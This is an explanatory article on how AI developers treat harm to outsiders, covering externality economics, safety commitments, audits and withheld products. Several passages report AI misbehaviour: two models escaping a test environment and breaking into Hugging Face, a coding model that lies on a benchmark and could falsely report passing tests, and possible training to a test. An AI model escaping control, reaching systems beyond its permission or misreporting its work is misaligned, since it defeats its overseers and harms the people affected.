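# When AI developers weigh harm to society: successes, failures and what separates them

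## What counts as concern for externalities, and how can an outsider recognise it?

AI developers are the companies that train the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and image generators. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company. Their decisions affect many people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Since 2018, several developers have shown explicit concern for these effects by stating publicly that they will influence what the companies build, sell or withhold. Some later accepted losses to keep to these statements, others gave way to commercial, competitive or government pressure, and several have done both. To tell these outcomes apart, an outsider needs to know why a company would neglect the rest of society and what actions would show that it doesn't.

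### Costs and benefits that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and who neither pay nor are paid for it. Externalities arise when prices don't reflect all the effects of a decision. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund primer, lists them among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

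Suppose a developer can run a safety test for $50 million before it releases a model. The test would save the company $20 million in expected losses from lawsuits, refunds and departing customers, and it would save everyone else $300 million in expected harm. Society as a whole would avoid $320 million of harm at a cost of $50 million. But the company would lose $30 million by running the test, so it will skip it if profit is its only aim. A law that made the company pay for a tenth of the harm to outsiders would bring it to the break-even point. Without such a law, a company that runs the test gives up $30 million to benefit others.

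The most serious externalities of AI come from misuse and catastrophe, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers or a system failing while it controls a power grid. Companies have a special reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra. Future generations, who may bear some of the harm, cannot sue or boycott the company.

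AI can also harm third parties in ways that fall short of catastrophe. For example, when a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer the consequences of its mistakes even though they aren't the customer.

Data centres add pollution and can push up electricity prices, and automation can put people out of work while others gain. If a data centre's demand raises the price of power, households lose and power producers gain. Economists call an effect that works through prices in this way a pecuniary externality, and they do not usually regard it as a sign of waste, as they would pollution. But households still pay more, so any account of how developers treat outsiders should include effects on bills and jobs, even though these are weaker evidence than pollution that an unregulated market is inefficient.

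Externalities can also be good. Econlib, an online library of economics, gives research and development as the standard example. A developer that publishes a method for making models safer cannot charge every rival that uses it, so companies produce less of this knowledge than would be worthwhile. They still tend to produce some, because they can usually keep part of the benefit and because most people are not perfectly selfish.

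Harm to a product's own users is not strictly an externality, because users take part in the exchange and can, in principle, refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. In practice they often cannot judge the danger, just as an airline passenger cannot inspect the aircraft's software. They may also ignore harm to their future selves, as many smokers do, which economists call an internality. These are real failures, but they differ from the $300 million in the example. Harm becomes an externality when it spreads beyond the user. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, the spouse who loses the household's income and the stranger whom the user attacks had no say in the purchase.

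### The race to the bottom

A developer with no competitors would still have reason to skip the $50 million test. Competition adds a second problem, the race to the bottom, in which each firm takes less care because its rivals do, and all end up worse off than if all had been careful. A simple example with two firms and invented payoffs shows this.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
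| Firm A is careful | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 14 |
| Firm A hurries | A gets 14, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If firm B is careful, firm A earns 10 by being careful too and 14 by hurrying to market. If B hurries, A earns 3 by being careful and 6 by hurrying. A therefore earns more by hurrying whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both hurry and earn 6, though each would have earned 10 if both had been careful. None of these figures includes the harm to outsiders.

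Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, saw AI development as a possible case of this problem and asked what would make mutual care rational. They name five factors, each of which can be related to the table. "High trust" is A's confidence that B will be careful. "Shared upside" is the reward when both are careful, here 10. "Low exposure" means a careful firm loses little if its rival hurries, so the 3 would be higher. "Low advantage" means a firm gains less by hurrying while its rival is careful, so the 14 would be lower. "Shared downside" means both firms do badly when both hurry, so the 6 would be lower.

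With these payoffs, trust alone gives neither firm a reason to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care earns A an expected 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and haste earns 14*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is larger for every possible *p*. If fines and lost customers cut the payoff for haste against a careful rival from 14 to 8, care has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* exceeds 0.6, so it then matters whether the firms trust each other.

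Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to bring such a change about. Developers can correct false beliefs about the risks and about one another, do safety research together, open more of their work to outside oversight, and support rewards for high standards and penalties for low ones. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard. The analysis assumes throughout that being first is a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false for AI, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

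They also expect repeated dealings to help, because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later. A formal model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a less comforting result. In each round, developers choose between a safe course and an unsafe one that costs less and is *s* times as fast. There is a large prize at the end, but a developer that has always taken the unsafe course loses everything with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. If that probability is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers learn to choose the safe course. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, the unsafe course is better even for the developers as a group. Between those values, developers drift into the unsafe course even though they would all gain from safety. When the unsafe course is twice as fast, this range runs from a 50% chance of losing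 everything to about 83%.

Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes no difference in this model. Rewarding safe developers and punishing unsafe ones can help, though punishment can also slow useful innovation. The model omits bystanders and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If bystanders' losses were counted, safety would be the better choice for society at risks well below 50%, but the developers' own incentives would not change.

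Seven years after Askell and colleagues described this worry, it had become a standard part of expert assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have little incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Much of the potential harm from AI affects third parties. The report's example is a system that lets people create sexual images of others without their consent, causing the victims psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice when competing with other countries.

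Liability could in principle make the company bear the cost, as in the safety test example. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law can do this, because the developer of a model, the firm that builds an application on it, the business that deploys it and its user may all share responsibility for one harm. They make no policy recommendations, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, urges policymakers to shape market incentives so that companies themselves bear the costs and receive the benefits of AI safety.

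The market-failure argument shows which way companies will err, but not how far. It also assumes that they want only profit. Askell and colleagues adopt that assumption as a kind of worst case but do not find it plausible, since companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

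### Telling concern from talk

If some companies do care, outsiders have trouble telling which. In 2018 OpenAI said what it would do if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most human work: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." Askell and colleagues cite the promise as one response to the danger of a race. But making the promise required little of OpenAI, and a company with no intention of stepping aside could have published the same sentence.

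The economist Michael Spence studied this kind of problem in 1973 for the labour market, where employers cannot see an applicant's ability directly. In his model, a signal is informative only if those who lack the quality in question find it too expensive to imitate. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies this condition to greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a company's environmental record. Closing a coal boiler meets the condition, but publishing a pledge to reach net-zero emissions does not, because it costs a heavy polluter as little as it costs anyone else.

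*Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. Toner was also a director of OpenAI, and by her account in Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, the paper's more favourable treatment of Anthropic helped to push the board's dispute with its chief executive to a crisis. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to keep its word. It distinguishes four kinds, taken from an international relations study, Quek (2021), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. They differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether later conduct can change it. The AI examples in the table are CSET's.

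| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What later conduct changes | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | Nothing | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret |

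CSET's definition fits tying hands best. A company bears a sunk cost whether or not it keeps its word, and the cost is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have refused to bear it. The same is true of installment costs. Imbrie and colleagues put Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its chatbot Claude and forgo the revenue in this category.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an insincere company would refuse such costs. The paper examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but much of the reasoning also applies to firms. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from appearing harmless while it builds up its strength, so it will gladly accept the same sunk or installment costs and wait. A developer that plans to drop its safeguards once it leads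 the market is in a similar position, as long as a reputation for care brings it staff, customers and lenient regulators in the meantime.

Tying hands also fails because the gain from breaking a commitment may grow until it far exceeds the embarrassment. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as a deposit that the sender loses if it breaks its word and gets back if it keeps its word. A deposit does not depend on anyone being outraged, but it would have to be larger than the gain from cheating, and governments have little experience with anything like it. No signal can keep the sender's intentions from changing, because the people who made the commitment may leave or change their minds.

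CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional, companies may assess costs differently from governments, and the openness that makes a signal credible can conflict with privacy and security.

### Four questions for every case

These arguments lead to four questions about any act that a developer presents as concern for society.

1. What did the act cost?
2. Would profit alone have led to it?
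3. Did it last under pressure?
4. Could outsiders check it?

The cost that matters is the net cost, which in the example is $30 million, although the test itself costs $50 million. In other cases the net cost includes sales that the company turned away. It also has to be judged against the company's size, since $30 million could close a start-up but would barely affect a company worth hundreds of billions. A high cost is evidence of seriousness but little evidence of results, because a developer can spend heavily on a safeguard that does not work. A cheap change to a default setting may prevent a great deal of harm, though an outsider would learn almost nothing from it about the people who ordered it.

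Profit needs a separate question because a company can have business reasons for safety work. If a large customer in the example insisted on the safety test, and the company stood to lose $60 million without it, even a developer with no interest in society would run the test. An observer who saw only the $50 million bill would mistake ordinary business for sacrifice. Askell and colleagues list several such business reasons, including the higher price of safer products, the company's reputation, and the wish to avoid lawsuits and burdensome regulation. The weight of each changes over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how companies can show good intent, covers how easily a company can fake a signal, how context alters its meaning, and how that meaning shifts once perverse incentives appear. A safety policy that set one developer apart in its first year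 may be a condition of selling to banks and governments a few years later. Profitable safety measures still protect people, but they don't show what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

Promises most often fail over time, because a commitment is usually easiest to keep on the day a company makes it. A promise is untested if keeping it has never required a sacrifice, and an observer should not count it as kept. After OpenAI paused over safety concerns in August 2026, Toner, who had long since left its board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported her view with the caution that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time before moving on, and that market pressure would help to determine how long such efforts lasted. Any judgement about whether a commitment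 has lasted therefore needs a date, because later events can overturn it.

Checking is hard because developers know much more than outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues note that companies know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since it protects trade secrets and the security of the models, but it makes some acts much harder to verify than others. Anyone can confirm that a company has published research, but only insiders can see whether it gave its safety team the computing power it had promised, unless the company discloses this or an employee speaks publicly.

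### Motives and missing evidence

Good answers to all four questions would still leave motives uncertain. A loss this year may be an investment in reputation that pays off in five years. A board may approve for commercial reasons what researchers proposed for moral ones, and an executive who acted for both reasons may not know which was decisive. Motive matters to the people a product affects mainly because it helps them predict what the company will do. A company that was careful because care was profitable will probably stop being careful when the profit ends.

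The evidence also has gaps, which can make a company look either less or more careful than it is. A company that abandons a dangerous project at the planning stage seldom announces it, and may have good reason not to, since an announcement could tell others what is possible. Outsiders therefore miss many careful decisions, and the ones they hear about are largely those that a company chose to publicise.

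Failures stay hidden too. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity in the company if they criticised it. Hetzner quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had never taken anyone's equity back and that the provision should never have existed. While the provision was in place, employees who had seen the company break a promise had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

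Some restraint and some failures never become public, so outsiders can't tell whether the public record makes AI developers look better or worse than they are. These gaps also distort comparisons between companies. A developer that publishes detailed commitments and lets its staff speak freely can look worse than one that promises and discloses nothing, because critics can see more of its lapses and broken promises.

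## How often do AI companies keep their promises?

Nobody has a full count, because many promises are too vague to check and companies keep much of the evidence private. In the most systematic study so far, researchers found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Companies mostly scored poorly in checks on later promises. In 2025 and 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI, Google and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) of failing to follow their own safety rules.

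### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two of the researchers searched what each company had itself published up to the end of 2024. They gave a company 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

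The average score was 52%, or 53% in a revised version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
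| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

Companies scored highest on labelling, but that score is inflated because those that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have strong commercial reasons to advertise that.

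Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. One of them, the data company Palantir, has zero in the paper's text but full marks in the detailed table. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average rises to 23%. Some of the signatories develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

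For some promises, few or no companies showed that they had followed through. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared risk information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, showed that they gave their safety teams real authority or resources. No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

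A company can score zero on a promise it kept, because except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. A company may also have good reason to keep its security measures secret. It can also earn a point without complying fully. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. They were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. For instance, Meta said that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was public.

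The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 52%. The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did, since they may have done the same things without signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. The members may be more careful or may just publish more.

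### Promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A safety framework is a company's rules for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. This promise was easier to check than most of those made to the White House, because it called for a public document by a fixed date.

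Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect both whether a company published a framework on time, which is a matter of fact, and whether its danger thresholds are clear and complete enough, which is a matter of opinion. The watchdog found the thresholds vague even at companies that met the deadline.

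Some companies published their frameworks late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by August 2025, though not all twelve had been in the original group at Seoul.

AI companies have promised to publish safety rules and to follow them, and researchers have measured the publishing much better than the following. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies on 65 criteria, but the criteria concern what the frameworks commit companies to do. It is harder to establish whether companies keep those commitments, because the tests and decisions take place inside the company.

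### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (fourth edition, July 2026). It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. The institute told them to judge against an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies, and let each expert decide how to weight the indicators. It averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

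| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, which affects how far the grades can be relied on. Its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results with the words "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which measures opinion more than conduct. The panel includes well-known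 academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also the founder of Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Companies that answer may also be more careful, or the other four may have lost marks for not answering. The White House study, which used different scorers and a stricter method, put the leading American companies in a similar order, again with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta. The levels differ because one project measures public evidence that companies kept some modest promises, on which OpenAI scored 83%, while the other grades how well they manage severe risks, on which it got a C.

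In the same index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. A count of kept promises would miss these changes. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", meaning that a company changes the rule as its models approach the point where it would apply. They said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

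### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project also tracks whether companies follow their own frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the project's cases into three types. A company can evade a rule by interpreting it so that it does not apply, ignore it by acting against its plain meaning, or rewrite it. The project wants stricter regulation, so the companies' replies to its accusations matter.

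**OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level of danger in cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards. The accusation matters legally because SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

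OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said a future version would clarify the intended meaning.

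Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the wording was not ambiguous, and Gallagher cites two other outside analysts who agreed. OpenAI's reading has a little support from before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from when the framework came out in 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber ability but added "probably".

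The system card also shows that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently, which is more damaging. It labelled the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. It also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguard out. According to the card, a US government testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. That doesn't prove the model could have carried out a long plan alone, but it makes the assumption that it couldn't look less cautious. OpenAI did monitor the model's use inside the company, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this fell short of an adequate safeguard.

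The argument about autonomy became harder to make in July 2026, when two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, reported that the Midas Project's founder again asked where the safeguards were. Other critics asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate protections. OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was conducting a review.

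By mid-August OpenAI had introduced misalignment monitoring for all agentic uses of its next model, Astra, that could interrupt risky activity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI took these steps before it concluded, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, that the model was Critical, so in this case it acted on early signs. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The safeguard in dispute in February might have added less overhead, but the figure helps explain why a company would prefer a narrow reading of such a rule.

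**Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think.** Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison overstates how much the model itself changed, because extra reasoning time alone can raise a score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, code and physics.

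When the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used it for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

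That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its rule, since a duty to evaluate a model is not a duty to publish the results at once. But outsiders had only the company's word, and its first answer had suggested that no new tests were needed. Google had also been late in spring 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, though it said then, too, that it had tested the model before release. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but had still not published it a week later.

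**xAI and the MASK limit.** xAI set the clearest rule of the three. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, it replaced a mostly placeholder draft with a fuller framework. Under that framework, xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

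The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. A coding assistant that falsely reports that its program passed every test can do real damage. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate if it fell "just below the threshold". We can't tell from the score alone whether the limit led xAI to make the model more honest or the company trained it to do better on this particular test.

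### How a rule fails

Gallagher classifies the OpenAI and Google cases as evasion and the xAI case as ignoring a rule. The distinction is less clear than those labels suggest, because xAI also claimed an exemption. The xAI case differs because the rule set a numerical threshold, which the model failed by a wide margin. The OpenAI and Google rules used terms that needed interpretation, such as "material increase", and each company was the first to interpret its own terms. No independent body settles such disputes before a release.

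xAI's precise limit made its failure easy to see, which gives companies a reason to write looser rules. The California law does not remove that incentive. It allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is tiny beside the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI. The state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The law also lets companies change their frameworks, so a developer that expects to miss its own standard can lower it first and break no rule at all. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds, and it did so openly, in a new version of its policy.

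Rewriting a rule is sometimes justified, since one from 2023 may require tests that no longer measure anything useful. Outsiders can check whether the new version protects people as well as the old one did, and whether the company announced the change before a model was about to fail the old rule. OpenAI does poorly on the second point, because it published its clarification, which narrowed the rule, on the day it released the model that needed it.

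## When have developers held back a product, and what did it cost them?

AI developers have held back facial recognition software, chatbots, models that can break into computers and, in December 2026, discoveries about the mathematics that protects the internet. Most of these decisions cost little revenue or lasted less than a year. The two most expensive were probably Google's and Anthropic's decisions to hold back their chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Both companies reversed those decisions within four months of the launch. OpenAI's cancellation of a new model in September 2026 may also prove costly, but the company has published no figures.

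Sceptics suspect that companies withhold products for their own benefit. A company that announces a model is too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the model is powerful, and a company that keeps a risky product off the market is less likely to be sued. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traces to 2019. The advertising explanation is most plausible when the danger is also a selling point, as with a model that is very good at hacking, and much less plausible when a company withholds a product because the product makes mistakes.

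### Facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of facial recognition within four days of one another in June 2020, as Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd. Police use this software to match a face in a photograph or video to a database, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had already found in *Gender Shades* (2018) that IBM's face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 35% of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

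| Company | What it gave up in 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | All sales of general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract for a British government system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition software, for one year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021, but the FBI later began using Rekognition for other purposes |
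| Microsoft | Sales to US police until Congress passed a law | It kept the ban and added further limits in 2022 and 2024 |

None of the three gave up much business. IBM left the whole market, but facial recognition had brought it little revenue. Amazon had police customers, but the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid only about $7 a month for its searches. Microsoft said it had no US police customers, so it lost only future sales. It had earlier refused to put facial recognition in a California police agency's cars and body cameras, which is better evidence of concern because the agency wanted to buy. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the withdrawals did little to limit their access to the technology.

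IBM and Amazon both defended their later contracts by pointing to the exact wording of their promises. IBM said the British system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance. Amazon said its ban covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations. OpenAI and xAI later interpreted their own safety rules in a similarly narrow way. Outsiders could at least see what was happening, because public bodies disclose many of their contracts and some of the software they use.

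Reputation explains these decisions better than advertising does, since a company doesn't attract customers by drawing attention to a product that may misidentify people. All three companies acted when public anger was at its height, and silence might have hurt them more than losing the sales.

Meta's withdrawal of face recognition from Facebook affected far more people. In November 2021 it shut down the system, which identified people in photographs, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion users. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on. But Meta did not charge for the feature, which had become a legal risk. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, who said Facebook had collected their face data without consent. Texas sued over the same feature three months after the shutdown, and Meta settled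 that case for $1.4 billion in 2024.

Meta said it dropped facial recognition because of society's growing concerns and the lack of clear rules. A company that cared only about profit could have made the same decision, so liability explains this case better than any other. In October 2024, only three years later, Meta began testing the technology again, this time for the narrower purposes of catching fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces and helping users who were locked out of their accounts.

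### Language models before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a version about a twelfth the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. This was an early example of staged release. OpenAI gave everyone a weak model first and then stronger ones, whereas companies usually give a model to a few users first and to more as the risks become clearer.

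OpenAI spent the nine months studying misuse with outside researchers, and reported no strong evidence of it. By November the full model was no longer unusual, because two recent graduates of Brown University had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and the software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model. OpenAI lost no sales from the delay because it had no product to sell, but some researchers criticised it for secrecy and exaggeration. Anyone could check what OpenAI had released and when.

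The advertising objection is partly convincing here. The warning brought GPT-2 far more attention than most research gets, and OpenAI was looking for money. It set up a for-profit arm that March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Marcus points out that some of the people behind the announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic, and argues that they have been doing the same thing ever since. But OpenAI gave the full model away, and it had little commercial reason to study the misuse of a free product.

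Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is much harder to explain as advertising, because the company announced nothing at the time. It finished training the first version that spring and used it for safety research. It later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Meanwhile, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

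Nobody knows how much Anthropic lost by holding Claude back in 2022. It was a small start-up and might have struggled to attract or serve millions of users. But ChatGPT became a household name, and even a small part of that advantage would have been worth a great deal. The delay is therefore among the stronger signs that a developer was concerned about harm to society. Anthropic did release Claude after ChatGPT came out, but by then holding it back could no longer prevent a race. Outsiders also have only the company's word for its reasons and for how good Claude was in 2022.

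Google unveiled LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but didn't release it to the public because of concerns about false, biased and offensive answers. Two researchers who had pressed for a release, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found a rival, Character.AI. Even after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because its reputation was at stake.

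Google's caution lasted about two months. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. It opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who had tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it.

Google probably lost an early lead in chatbots by being cautious. Part of the cost became visible in 2024, when it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Most of its revenue came from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce that revenue and expose Google to blame for wrong answers. Once ChatGPT threatened search anyway, waiting no longer protected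 the business, and Google quickly reversed course. The speed of that change suggests that commercial reasons explained much of the delay.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

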